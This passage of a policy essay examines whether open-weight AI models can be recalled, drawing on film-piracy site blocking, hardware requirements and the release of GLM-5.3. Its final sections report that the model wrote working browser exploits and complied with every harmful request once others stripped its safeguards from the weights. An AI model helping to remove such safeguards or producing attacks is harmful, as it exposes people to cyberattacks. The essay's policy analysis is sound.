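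**Hostile holders** of the model will keep it despite a recall notice, and may value it more if it becomes harder to get. The operators of the Telegram bot had no reason to follow the example of DeepNude's maker, who withdrew the app. A recall can affect such holders only indirectly, by cutting off the websites, payment services and rented computers they rely on.

If businesses account for most of a model's use, a recall could still remove most of its everyday harm. No public data show how the use of any open model is divided among the three groups.

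### Whether recalling weights is futile

Open models particularly worry safety advocates because a release is almost impossible to reverse (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Past withdrawals support this if the aim is to remove every copy. WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours, but that was long enough for people to copy it.

But advocates of removing models from hubs usually have a more modest aim. Thiel wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet", according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Determined offenders would still have the model, but others would be less likely to come across it. The 39% figure is consistent with such an effect but can't prove it, and this removal was a weak test because Hugging Face allowed the copies.

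Film piracy provides better evidence on what happens when several sites act together. In 2012 British internet providers had to block The Pirate Bay, the best-known source of pirated films. Brett Danaher and colleagues found no increase in the use of legal services, because many users went to other pirate sites. After a court ordered the blocking of 19 sites in 2013, their former users' visits to legal subscription services rose by 12%. Removing a model from one hub might likewise achieve little, while removing it from all the main ones could make some people switch to a safer model. The comparison is imperfect because people return to pirate sites for more films but need to download a model only once.

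Hardware requirements are a more reliable obstacle, but only for large models. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, while ordinary home computers have 16 or 32 GB. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls this hurdle brutal. Mage-Flow needs only 18 to 20 GB, so a hobbyist with a good graphics card can run it, and the compressed version of VibeVoice needs even less. Cloud companies could therefore do much to enforce a recall of GLM-5.3, but little to enforce a recall of a small voice or image model.

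GLM-5.3 is a powerful hacking tool for anyone who can afford the hardware to run it. In September, Anthropic found that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports. By Z.ai's own figures, it is slightly better than Fable 5 at finding security flaws but worse at exploiting them. The US government had forced Fable 5 offline in June, partly because it feared such abilities, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched them.

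When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it still held every copy of the weights. It withheld them because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It released the weights two weeks later. Anthropic's tests the following month found that the model complied with every harmful request once someone had removed the safeguards. The delay postponed the danger, but the extra safeguards did not last once other people could alter the weights.
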